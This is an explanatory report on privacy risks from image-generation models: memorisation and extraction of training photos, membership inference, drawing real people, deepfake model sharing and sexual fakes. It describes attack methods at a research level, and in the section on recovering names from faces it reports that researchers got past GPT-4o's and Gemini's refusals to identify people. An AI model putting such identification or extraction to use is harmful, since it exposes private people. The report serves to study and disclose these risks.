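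Imagen, a Google model that was not public at the time, was more prone to copying. The team recovered 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training pictures and 3 of its 500 most unusual ones. Each of those 3 appeared only once in the training set. For someone like Ilse, they matter more than the 109 from Stable Diffusion, because they show that a model can copy a picture even when the training set doesn't repeat it. The team attributes Imagen's greater copying to its having more than twice as many weights as Stable Diffusion and training for longer on a smaller set.

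### Repetition, captions and the size of the training set

Every copy of a picture in the training data is another chance for training to adjust the weights towards reproducing it. With enough copies, the network can reduce its error more by fitting that one picture than by learning about pictures in general.

Nasr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the collection, and generated about a million pictures, which included copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number of copied training pictures fell to 986, a drop of only about a quarter. They expect deduplication to work much better on web-sized collections, where copying was more closely linked to repetition. In another experiment, they added pictures of pure noise to the training set, and some reached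 the highest possible score on their measure of exposure after only two insertions.

Captions matter about as much as repetition in causing copying, according to follow-up work by Somepalli and colleagues summarised in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026). Models that take text prompts commonly copy training images, much more than models that don't. One likely reason is that an unusual caption works as a label for a single picture. "Ilse Varrow at the lake" is quite a distinctive label, but the effect is probably weak with only one training example.

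Memorization also depends on the size of the training set. According to the same summary, Bonnaire and colleagues found in 2025 that a model needs about the same amount of training to produce good pictures whatever the size of the set, but that the amount of training before it begins to memorize grows in proportion to that size. A developer with billions of pictures can therefore stop well before copying starts, while a hobbyist with ten has almost no room to do so. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds, from earlier research, that LoRA adapters memorize more at higher rank, a setting that determines how large the add-on file is.

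### Shop pictures that ordinary requests bring out

Deduplication looks for pictures that match as a whole. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes copies that it misses, called template verbatims, in which the model reproduces a training picture largely intact but varies one region. Webster extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, and found that systems that deduplicate their training sets still produce template verbatims.

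Online shops are a major source of repeated photographs. A print-on-demand site keeps one photograph of a man in a white T-shirt, and its software pastes thousands of designs onto the shirt. Each image has its own caption and differs enough from the others to pass as a new picture, but the man is the same in all of them.

*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* started from this observation and needed no access to the training set. The researchers collected 108 short product phrases from the category pages of such shops, added a colour or a simple pattern to each, and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a single graphics card. Software masked the area where the design goes and compared the rest of the pictures. They then traced the sources by image search and by browsing the shops' pages, and identified 67 templates from 43 of the 108 phrases.

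Some of the templates are photographs of real people who modelled the clothes, and the researchers could identify one of them by name. In the 2023 study, someone had typed Ann Graham Lotz's name and received a known photograph of her. Here a request for a T-shirt produced a photograph of a person the user had not asked for, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the face was real. If the user posts the picture, it may also end up in a later model's training set.

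This could happen by accident, though probably not often. Of 7.13 million logged Midjourney requests, 12,706 (about one in 560) contained one of the phrases. The researchers ran 35 short examples from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion logs, and 15 produced a known template. They had chosen examples that seemed promising, so the rate for all requests containing such a phrase is probably lower.

Standard similarity scores also often missed copying from templates. Some outputs, for example, combined a tattoo from one photograph with hair from another. The researchers showed 70 volunteers source pictures beside generated ones, and the volunteers largely agreed with them about which generated pictures had copied elements.

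Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, had already found that existing detectors do much worse when a model copies only part of a picture, and built a better one. When the template researchers tried it, it caught 72% of their templates, but only 52% of the pictures it flagged were templates. The accompanying fix reduced the number of phrases that produced a template from 28 to 22.

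Sharma and Martiniani found the same kind of material without making any requests. They partly obscured a picture with noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 restore it, and repeated this thousands of times. The images kept changing for a while and then settled on particular scenes, including a room with a yellow chair that persisted for more than 2,000 rounds. An image search found the room on shopping sites, which use it as a backdrop for wall art. The method needs neither captions nor the training set, but it does need control over the generation process, which users of an open-weight model have. It produced stock photographs, watermarks and page templates, all of which appear many times on the web.

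### Was my photograph used?

Even if a model can't reproduce a photograph, training on it may leave a trace. Membership inference uses such traces to estimate whether a photograph was in the training set. In the simplest version, a tester adds noise to the photograph and measures the model's error in predicting that noise. Training lowers this error for pictures in the training set, so an unusually small error suggests that the photograph was one of them.

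Some photographs are easier to restore than others, whether or not the model trained on them. Stronger tests therefore use comparison models, some trained with the photograph and some without, to learn how small an error suggests that the model trained on it. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues used this method to identify 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the pictures the model had not trained on. Pictures unlike the rest of the collection were the easiest to identify.

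Training comparison models is affordable for generators of tiny pictures but not for a commercial generator. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubinski, 2024) found that attacks meant to tell whether a picture was in the training data performed drastically worse on Stable Diffusion once the test was fair. Some earlier tests had taken the training pictures from one source and the comparison pictures from another, so software could tell the two groups apart by source without detecting any trace of training.

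Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, test whether a model was trained on a photograph by only sending requests and receiving pictures, as an ordinary customer can. They have a language model reword the photograph's caption in many ways, then generate pictures from each version. If the image model was trained on the photograph, the pictures should stay close to it despite small changes in wording; otherwise, they should vary more.

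On four versions of Stable Diffusion, the method rated a random training picture as more likely to be training data than a random outside picture about 66% of the time. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the outside pictures, the method caught between 14% and 18% of the training pictures. This was better than any of the seven methods it was compared with, including some that need access to the model's internals.

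These error rates would not help Ilse much. Let $p$ be the share of tested photographs that the model really trained on. If the test catches 16% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the chance that a flagged photograph was used is

$$\frac{0.16\,p}{0.16\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 10,000 people each test one photograph:

| Photographs really used | Flagged correctly | Flagged by mistake | Chance that a flagged photograph was used |
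|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 16 | 495 | 3% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 160 | 450 | 26% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 800 | 250 | 76% |

In the first row, nearly all positive results are wrong because there are so many more unused photographs for the test to misclassify, which is known as the base-rate problem. A negative result is even less informative. It lowers Ilse's chance only from 1% to about 0.9%, because the test misses most of the photographs that the model did train on. To interpret either result, she would need to know the share in the first column, and nobody outside the company knows it for an undisclosed training set. If the training set were a public collection like LAION's, she could look herself up in it.

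Testing many pictures together works much better. Qi and colleagues could distinguish sets of 30 training pictures from sets of 30 outside pictures more than 95% of the time on the same measure. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly argues that a test of whether a person's pictures were used is stronger when it has several of them. This could help a photographer whose whole portfolio a crawler copied. It would help Ilse only if most of her 30 pictures had been used, since the unused ones would weaken the signal.

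Qi and colleagues also ran the method on DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, where it again outperformed the alternatives. But OpenAI and Google have not published those models' training sets, so the score depends on the researchers' assumption that the companies trained on the test pictures from LAION and not on the Flickr photographs from 2025.

### Preventing copies, or only hiding them

Nasr and colleagues recommend deduplication that compares the pictures themselves, not only their web addresses and captions. Differential privacy is a stricter method that gives a mathematical privacy guarantee by limiting how much any one picture can change the weights and adding noise to each change. When the team tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with very weak guarantees.

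Both methods must be in place before training begins. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that people who build products on a finished model usually have no say in how its developer trained it. Much recent work therefore tries to stop copying during generation.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents one such fix. Cross-attention, which matches the emerging picture to the caption, consists of parallel units called heads. The researchers measured how much each head's behavior changes when the network runs with the request instead of an empty one. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the first four of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers change far more than the rest, while for other pictures the changes are spread fairly evenly.

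To check that these heads cause the copying, the researchers weakened the three most affected heads in each of the early layers, and similarity to the training pictures dropped sharply. Weakening the three least affected heads changed almost nothing. Their fix leaves the heads on and subtracts only the part of each head's output that the request adds.

They tested it on 500 requests known to bring out memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 from Stable Diffusion 2.0:

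| | Similarity to the training picture, before | After | Match to the request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

After the fix, the pictures follow these requests somewhat less closely, but quality on 500 ordinary requests hardly changed. Lian and colleagues also tried the fix on Stable Diffusion 3, where only 32 of the 500 old requests still produced pictures with a similarity above 0.30, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. On those 32, the fix lowered the average similarity from 0.34 to 0.22.

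*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to suspect that fixes for copying only block access to memorized pictures and don't remove them from the model. The paper examines two older fixes for Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo and Wanda, which delete the weights that seem responsible for copying. Before the fixes, the model reproduced 98% of the memorized pictures when given their captions. Afterwards, it reproduced 20% with NeMo and none with Wanda.

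The researchers then skipped captions and searched directly for lists of numbers, like those the text encoder produces from a caption, that would make the repaired model output each picture. This search recovered 99% of the pictures after repair with NeMo and 72% after repair with Wanda. It recovered almost none of the pictures that the model had not memorized, so it was not simply forcing the model to draw whatever the researchers wanted. Searches from 100 random starting points all led to the same memorized picture, by different routes through the network.

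One paper finds memorization in a few heads, and the other finds that it has no particular location. Both can be right if the heads connect the caption to the picture while the picture itself is spread across the weights. The heads that Lian and colleagues identify contain 61% of the units that NeMo targets, so their fix may well fail the same search. The fix also works during generation, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

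Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the pictures by fine-tuning the entire model. They repeatedly searched for number lists that triggered each copy and trained the model to produce similar but different pictures from them. Afterwards only 2% came back, and image quality did not suffer. The same approach with a small LoRA adapter failed. Their method requires a list of the memorized pictures, so a developer can use it only on copies that somebody has already found. The search also needs the target picture to guide it, so it can show that the picture is still in the model, but a stranger could not use it to discover a photograph they had never seen.

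### How safe is a private photograph?

There is a good case that private photographs are fairly safe in large models. The 2023 study needed 175 million attempts to find about a hundred copies, mostly of pictures that appeared at least a hundred times in the training data, and few family photographs are repeated that often. Developers have since removed duplicates more carefully, and Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that this has reduced memorization. The low count for Stable Diffusion 3 also supports this case, although the 500 requests used to test it came from an older model.

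This reasoning assumes a large training set, but fine-tuning sets are small. Wu and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on sets such as ten paintings by one artist or several pictures of one object, as well as fine-tuned models that people had shared on Hugging Face. Their method compares the model before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference, which pushes the results towards the pictures used for fine-tuning. In most cases it recovered about 20% of those pictures. The method needs both versions of the model, which are usually free to download, and the researchers mostly assumed that it also had the captions.

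Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host tens of thousands of these models. If a stranger fine-tunes a model on Ilse's photographs and shares the file, people who download it may be able to recover some of those photographs, including ones she never put online. This seems to be the most serious risk of copying for an ordinary person, and removing duplicates from web collections doesn't reduce it.

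The type of generator may matter as well. Autoregressive image models build a picture by predicting each piece from the earlier ones. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, extracted 698 training pictures from one such model, VAR-d30, with only 5,000 attempts. They extracted 36 from another model and 5 from a third, which has a diffusion component. Their test for whether a picture was in the training data caught 94.57% of training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For comparable diffusion models, the detection rate was 6.38%.

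The extraction gave the model the beginning of a training picture and let it complete the rest, so an attacker would already need part of the photograph. The models were also research systems trained on ImageNet, a collection far smaller than LAION-5B. The membership result is harder to dismiss, but if only 1% of the tested photographs had been used in training, about half of the positive results would be wrong.

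Low averages can also hide people who are badly exposed. When Nasr and colleagues compared a diffusion model with a GAN, an older type of generator, they found that both had copied 244 of the same pictures. The two would have shared about 10 by chance. Some pictures are apparently easy for almost any model to memorize, and their subjects have no way of knowing it. People whose pictures are widely repeated are not always public figures, as the T-shirt models show. A private person whose photograph spread worldwide in a news story could be in the same position.

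Very few generators have been tested thoroughly. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that bring out memorized pictures, so nearly every study uses it. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* could test Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 only with phrases that had worked on the older model. It found weaker traces, sometimes just a person in a familiar pose, but would have missed any template that only the newer models had memorized. The tests of DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 covered whether pictures were in the training data, not whether the models could copy them. Later hosted generators may copy less because their developers clean the data better, or more because, like Imagen, they are larger and trained for longer. Outsiders can't check by repeating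 the 2023 experiment because they don't have the training captions.

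## How can a model draw a particular person?

A model can draw a particular person in three ways, which require different numbers of photographs. If the training set contains several hundred pictures of someone, with the name in the captions, a request that mentions the name may be enough. Otherwise, a user can fine-tune the model on about twenty photographs. Many current models also accept a single photograph and draw the same person in a new scene. All three methods work for a film star, but only the last works for someone who has just one picture online, such as a photograph her brother posted on a blog.

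The methods also leave the face in different places, which determines who could remove it.

| Method | What it needs | What holds the face | Who could remove or refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | Several hundred captioned pictures in the training set | The model's weights | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning | About 20 photographs | Usually a small add-on file | Everyone who has a copy of the file |
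| Supplied photograph | One clear photograph | The user's request | The provider, if the model is hosted |

### How famous a person has to be

A model needs many training pictures of a person to draw their real face from the name alone, which is called identity memorization. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*. They compared people who appear different numbers of times in LAION's collections. A more direct method would be to train many generators from scratch, each with a different number of pictures of one person, but they estimated that this would cost around $10 million.

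The study covered 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. For each person, the researchers searched the captions for the name, then used face recognition to discard the pictures that didn't show that person, about 40% of the total. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, scored how closely these resembled the training pictures, and looked for the number of training pictures at which the scores changed abruptly. Imitation began at between 200 and 600 training pictures, depending on the model and on whether the subject was a face or an artist's style.

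This range is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a safety limit. The method assumes that all faces are equally easy to learn and that every picture of a face counts equally. It also covers only Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, which are old models. But Ilse has one captioned picture, so even a large error would leave her well below the range. A regional politician or a minor actor could easily be above it.

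### Telling a learned face from an invented one

When a user types a name and gets a convincing portrait, the picture alone doesn't show whether the face is that person's or the model made it up. Verma's method can't settle this for most commercial models, because it needs access to the training set. Alper and colleagues designed the NAMESAKES test to need only prompts and the resulting pictures.

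The researchers made a control name for each of their 1,269 public figures by changing a few letters, turning Jodie Foster into Jolie Fuster, for example. None of the altered names matched the name of any of about 190,000 people with Wikipedia entries. They used each of four models to generate four pictures for every real and altered name, about 40,000 pictures in all. The models were two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and two of Flux, an open-weight family that Black Forest Labs released in 2024.

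A face recognition program turned each face into a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers scaled to have length 1. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical lists and usually near 0 for strangers. If $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ generated faces and $g$ is that of a real photograph, the reference similarity is

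$$s_{\text{ref}}=\frac{e_1\cdot g+e_2\cdot g+\dots+e_k\cdot g}{k}$$

A high value means that the model draws the actual person. Computing it requires a photograph, however, so the researchers looked for something that would predict it without one. Their main measure is dispersion, the average squared distance of the generated faces from their mean $\bar e$:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|e_i-\bar e\|^2$$

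If a model has learned a face, it should draw roughly the same one each time. If it hasn't, the faces should vary. Because every embedding has length 1, the formula reduces to $\delta = 1-\|\bar e\|^2$. With four pictures, $\|\bar e\|^2$ is the average of 16 products. Four of them compare an embedding with itself and equal 1, and the other twelve average $c$, the mean similarity between different pictures. So

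$$\delta = 1-\frac{1+3c}{4}$$

Four pictures that clearly show one person might have $c=0.6$, which gives a dispersion of 0.30. Four that look like different people might have $c=0.1$, which gives 0.675. Images of the altered names on SDXL had an average dispersion of 0.58, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.23. The faces SDXL invents for one name therefore share a general type that the name suggests.

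The second measure is how closely the average face for a name resembles the average face for the most similar other name. Invented faces tend to look much like others in the list, while a learned face should be distinctive.

The researchers combined the two measures and used them to predict the reference similarity and to try to tell real names from altered ones. They report the result of the second test as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen real name as more familiar than a randomly chosen altered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

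| Model | Share of variation in reference similarity predicted | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux Dev | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux Schnell | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

A good test should produce weak figures like those in the last column, because if a model can't draw an obscure person, that person's name should have the same effect as a made-up one. Fame is only a rough guide to which people a model can draw, since its correlation with reference similarity was between 0.36 and 0.53. This may be partly because the researchers measured fame by a single day's Wikipedia page views.

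The test is much less informative about one person than about a thousand. At the error rates published for SDXL, it would flag about 15 of every 100 altered names as real. If Ilse tested her own name, a positive result would probably be a false alarm. The researchers advise against treating a result for a single name as conclusive.

The sample is also lopsided, since 938 of the 1,269 people are white, 757 are men, and all have Wikipedia entries. Both the measures and the thing they predict depend on face recognition, which works less well on some groups. When online workers judged how much 100 of the generated faces resembled the real people, their ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.74 for white faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. The correlation was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. The lower correlation for women is a serious weakness in a privacy test, because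 users most often want to draw women.

Models also differ considerably in how well they draw real people. SDXL drew the actress Casey Wilson recognisably, while the Flux models returned a generic woman. Flux users have long complained that it is poor at celebrities, and some suspect that the developer removed names from the training captions. If so, that would be a sensible precaution against identity memorization, but users soon found another way to generate celebrities with Flux.

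### From a face back to a name

Some models trained on captioned pictures can also go from a face to a name. Webster and Furon showed this for CLIP models in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, a paper from a 2025 computer vision conference. LAION used a CLIP model to compare captions with pictures, and Stable Diffusion uses the text half of one to process requests.

The researchers started with photographs of about 8,000 people and a list of roughly a million names, most of them from Wikipedia's pages on living people. For each photograph, they found the name that CLIP scored as the best match. Across many photographs of one person, the correct name tends to come up repeatedly, while the other matches are spread among wrong names. The researchers accepted a name only if it came up sufficiently more often than the next most common one.

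With the most vulnerable model, this identified about a third of the people, and fewer than one in 200 accepted names was wrong. With only ten photographs per person, the share identified fell to 19%. With some other models, it identified almost no one at the same strictness, and the models' size did not explain the difference.

Blurring the faces in training pictures did not prevent identification. CommonPool's makers had trained some CLIP models on pictures with blurred faces, and the method still identified 16% of the people from one of these models at the same strictness. Webster and Furon tested another under a looser standard that allowed 5% errors. The success rate was 36% with whole head shots but 2% with crops that showed only the face, so the model relied heavily on hair and surroundings. They conclude that the blurring was probably too weak. Faces that CommonPool's detector missed,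 and so left unblurred, may also have contributed.

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use of their models to identify people from pictures, and say the models will refuse. Webster and Furon bypassed the refusals of several commercial models. Given one picture of each of 4,000 people, GPT-4o included the right name among about ten guesses for 52% of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 33%. Both models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for later versions.

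All this applies to people with a public record. About 7,000 of the 8,000 names appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION's English-language collection. A stranger who photographed Ilse on a train could not learn her name this way, but might find it with an ordinary face search engine that had indexed her brother's blog.

### Fine-tuning on a few photographs

Fine-tuning lets a model draw people who aren't famous. DreamBooth, which researchers at Google and Boston University published in 2022, showed that three to five pictures of a subject could be enough. The method pairs the pictures with a rare, nearly meaningless word and continues the usual noise-guessing training until the word stands for the subject.

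Training on so few pictures has an obvious side effect. The network can reduce its error by making everybody look like the subject. DreamBooth counters this by adding a second kind of picture, which the original model produces itself, showing people in general. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t,c')\|^2$$

The first part is the error on the subject's photographs $x$ with their special caption $c$. The second is the error on the general pictures $x'$ with an ordinary caption $c'$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this error. The second part helps the model keep drawing people in general as it did before and link the new face only to the new word.

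DreamBooth produced a complete altered copy of the model, which was several gigabytes in size. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had invented in 2021 for language models, trains only a correction to the original weights. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables. Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a million numbers in all. If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, they have 16,000 numbers between them, or 1.6% as many. Only those need training and only those need sharing.

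Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that many makers of these files used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and that the training can take about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Some of the most popular files used about 200. Celebrities remain the easiest subjects because photographs of them are plentiful, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan. But many private people have 20 photographs of themselves on a social media account, and nearly everyone has a friend or former partner with 20 photographs of them on a phone.

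### Whose faces people share

Makers often upload their files to public sites. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) instead used a "person of interest" flag in the site's data and counted 33,804 add-on files in January 2025, or 15% of all add-ons there. The two counts are reassuringly close, although neither would include unlabelled files.

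Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed a narrower set of Stable Diffusion and Flux models and found 2,083 that depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women. Many uploaders' tags pointed to sexual use. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

Flux draws few celebrities well from their names, but fine-tuning can add their likenesses, and the model became a popular base for add-ons that depict real people. By December 2024, four months after its release, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

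It is harder to say how many of the subjects are private people. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the person each file depicts and kept the cases where the answers agreed, which gave a list of 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among the women. The procedure drops anyone the language models don't recognise, so it would miss a file depicting somebody's colleague. At least some such files exist. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carried an Instagram tag, and Hawkins and colleagues found that one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

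In late 2023, Civitai also launched a "bounty" system, in which a user describes a model or picture and offers a reward in the site's currency. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a private person with no significant presence online. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 requests made up to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 were for a real person, and 289 of those were for a woman. Rewards averaged five or six dollars, though comments suggest that some requesters paid more outside the system. Civitai barred requests for real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them.

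### What the sharing sites have changed

At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so a model was acceptable as long as the pictures advertising it were. In May 2025 the site banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July a smaller rival, Tensor.Art, announced "temporary" limits on models of celebrities, also because of pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

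Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had given uploaders notice, and a group of users organised to save the files first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where their uninformative names kept them out of searches for the celebrity. Hugging Face did not answer the outlet's questions. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a clause in its rules against content published without the consent of the people in it, and thought that nearly all such models broke it, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade them.

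Almost all sites that share image models now have stricter written rules. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed eight of these sites and found that seven publish content rules, all of which prohibit or restrict models of real people. It still found 935 such models openly advertised as of May 2026.

That figure does not mean that the number of models fell from 50,000 to 935. Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and relied on each page's description of its model, so they would have missed a file named "test". They describe their totals as a lower bound. Their count also includes copies of the same model on different sites.

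Models deleted from one site often remain available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had already removed 12% of the harmful models listed on an archive site that collects links to models from other sites. They count models of violence and copied characters as harmful, as well as models of real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* looked only at sexual models that 4chan users had shared, and found that 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. It concludes that sites should concentrate on stopping such models before publication. Wagner and Cetinic add that no ban can reach the files already on people's own computers.

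Still, the ban probably did some good. A casual user could once type an actress's name into a popular site and download a file for drawing her face, but now has to know where to look. The ban did less for a private person whose former partner makes such a file at home, since that file may never appear on any site.

### One photograph

The newest method needs no training on the person. The user supplies a photograph and describes a new scene, and the model draws the person in that scene.

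Older editing tools could do part of this. They could add some noise to the photograph and then remove it while following a request, but the face tended to turn into somebody else's. They could also leave the pixels of the face alone and redraw everything around them, but then the head kept its original angle and lighting.

Current models usually take the photograph as an extra input. A program converts it into lists of numbers, much as the text encoder does with words, and the network can consult them at every step while it removes noise. Training uses pairs of pictures that show one subject in two different settings. If $r$ is the first picture and $x$ the second, the network learns to minimise

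$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c,r)\|^2$$

The caption $c$ describes the second picture's setting but can't convey exactly what the person looks like, so the network can only get the face right by taking it from $r$. Over many pairs, it learns to transfer faces from one picture to another without having to learn any particular face.

NAMESAKES could therefore correctly report that a model can't draw Ilse from her name, even though the same model could draw her from the jetty picture in seconds.

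One photograph shows a face from one angle, and the model has to fill in the rest, so it may get the profile, the teeth or the build wrong. Fine-tuning on twenty pictures should give a more faithful likeness across many poses. One photograph is probably enough to deceive somebody who glances at a phone.

### Impersonation, false scenes and the wrong face

Much of the harm from these methods involves no nudity. A reverse image search can expose a fake profile that uses a stolen photograph, but newly generated pictures of the same face have no original to find. With a fine-tuned file, an impostor can also show the person on holiday, at work and with a dog, as a real account would. Wang and colleagues found 40 models whose pages advertised a service for creating social media accounts in bulk and building their followings.

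They also found 16 models of particular online creators whose makers said they had trained them on the creators' social media pictures. One maker listed four sites as sources, including the creator's subscription page. Anyone who has such a model can produce pictures that they would otherwise have to buy from the creator.

False scenes can mislead people even when their maker doesn't intend it. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, and said in his post that they were generated. Other people shared them without the explanation. Trump had a press office and wide news coverage, and the public soon learned that no arrest had taken place. If someone sent Ilse's employer a generated picture of her stealing from a shop, she would have to prove by herself that it was false.

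A model can also attach an invented face to a real person's name. Suppose a small website writes about a court case in which Ilse Varrow is a witness, has no photograph of her, and asks an image generator for a portrait. The model returns a plausible woman. Readers connect Ilse's name with a face that isn't hers, and perhaps with a stereotype, since the face is based partly on what her name suggests about her origin. The picture may also resemble another woman who has nothing to do with the case. A crawler may later collect it with "Ilse Varrow" as the caption. Nobody has copied or exposed anything about her, so remedies that depend on finding her photograph or her face would not work.

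### Satire, portraits and the rules of hosted services

People also have good reasons to draw real people. Cartoonists have long put politicians in scenes that never happened, and 404 Media noted that two of the models Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin, whom users might well want to mock. A news organisation may want a labelled image to illustrate a reconstruction. The most common legitimate use is probably people making pictures of themselves, such as a professional portrait or an astronaut picture to send to friends.

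These uses are a stronger argument for tools that can draw real people than for a public library of models that draw other people's faces. Someone who wants a portrait of herself can fine-tune a model privately or upload one photograph, so a ban on sharing such models would hardly affect her. Satirists would lose more, but they are a small part of the traffic. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent on any of the pages they examined for models of real people.

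Consent is also hard to check. In three of the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected, the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, the requester said the woman was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Any of these claims may have been true, but Civitai had no way to verify them.

Hosted services have moved from refusing requests for named people towards judging what the picture shows. In 2023, OpenAI designed DALL·E 3 to decline requests for public figures by name. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. It relied on its rules against content such as sexual or violent material, and applied stricter limits to images of children. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months in 2024, then allowed them again, except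 for realistic pictures of identifiable individuals. By August 2025 it was promoting Gemini's ability to keep the faces of friends and family consistent from one edit to the next.

This approach allows satire and lets people edit their own photographs without proving who they are. It also means that a service will often accept a photograph of a stranger if the requested scene looks harmless. A picture of Ilse at a restaurant with a man she has never met could do her a good deal of damage without breaking any obvious content rule. An opt-out list helps a public figure whose name or face the service can recognise. To protect Ilse the same way, a provider would have to store her face embedding and compare it with every upload, which many people would also regard as a privacy problem.

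OpenAI tried asking for consent first when it launched its Sora video app in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves and chose who else could use their likeness. This process gives far better evidence of consent than a comment under a paid request, though it covers only people who sign up.

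## How do image generators come to make sexual images of real people?

To make a fake nude, an image generation model usually combines a body and a face from different sources. It learned about bodies from its training set, and the user supplies the face with a photograph, a name or a fine-tuned add-on file.

### Why the ability arises

Much of the web is sexual, so a crawler collects sexual pictures along with everything else. Developers can filter them out, as the makers of the CommonPool dataset tried to do, but filters miss some and not every developer uses one. A model trained on the remaining pictures learns what naked bodies look like in the same way it learns what other things look like.

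An image generator needs no special training to put a particular person's face on a nude body. These models are useful because they can combine things that never appeared together in a training picture, such as a named politician and a spacesuit. A model that can put a photographed face into a holiday portrait can also put it into a sexual scene. It guesses the body from the pose, build and skin visible in the photograph. The picture therefore doesn't show how the person really looks undressed, but viewers can't see that the body is a guess.

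Models sometimes add sexual content that nobody requested. *CE-SDWV* (2025), which presents a method for removing a concept from a trained model, used a test collection with many requests that seem unrelated to sex, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew sexual elements for some of them. Someone who asks for an innocent picture of a colleague could therefore get a more revealing one than expected.

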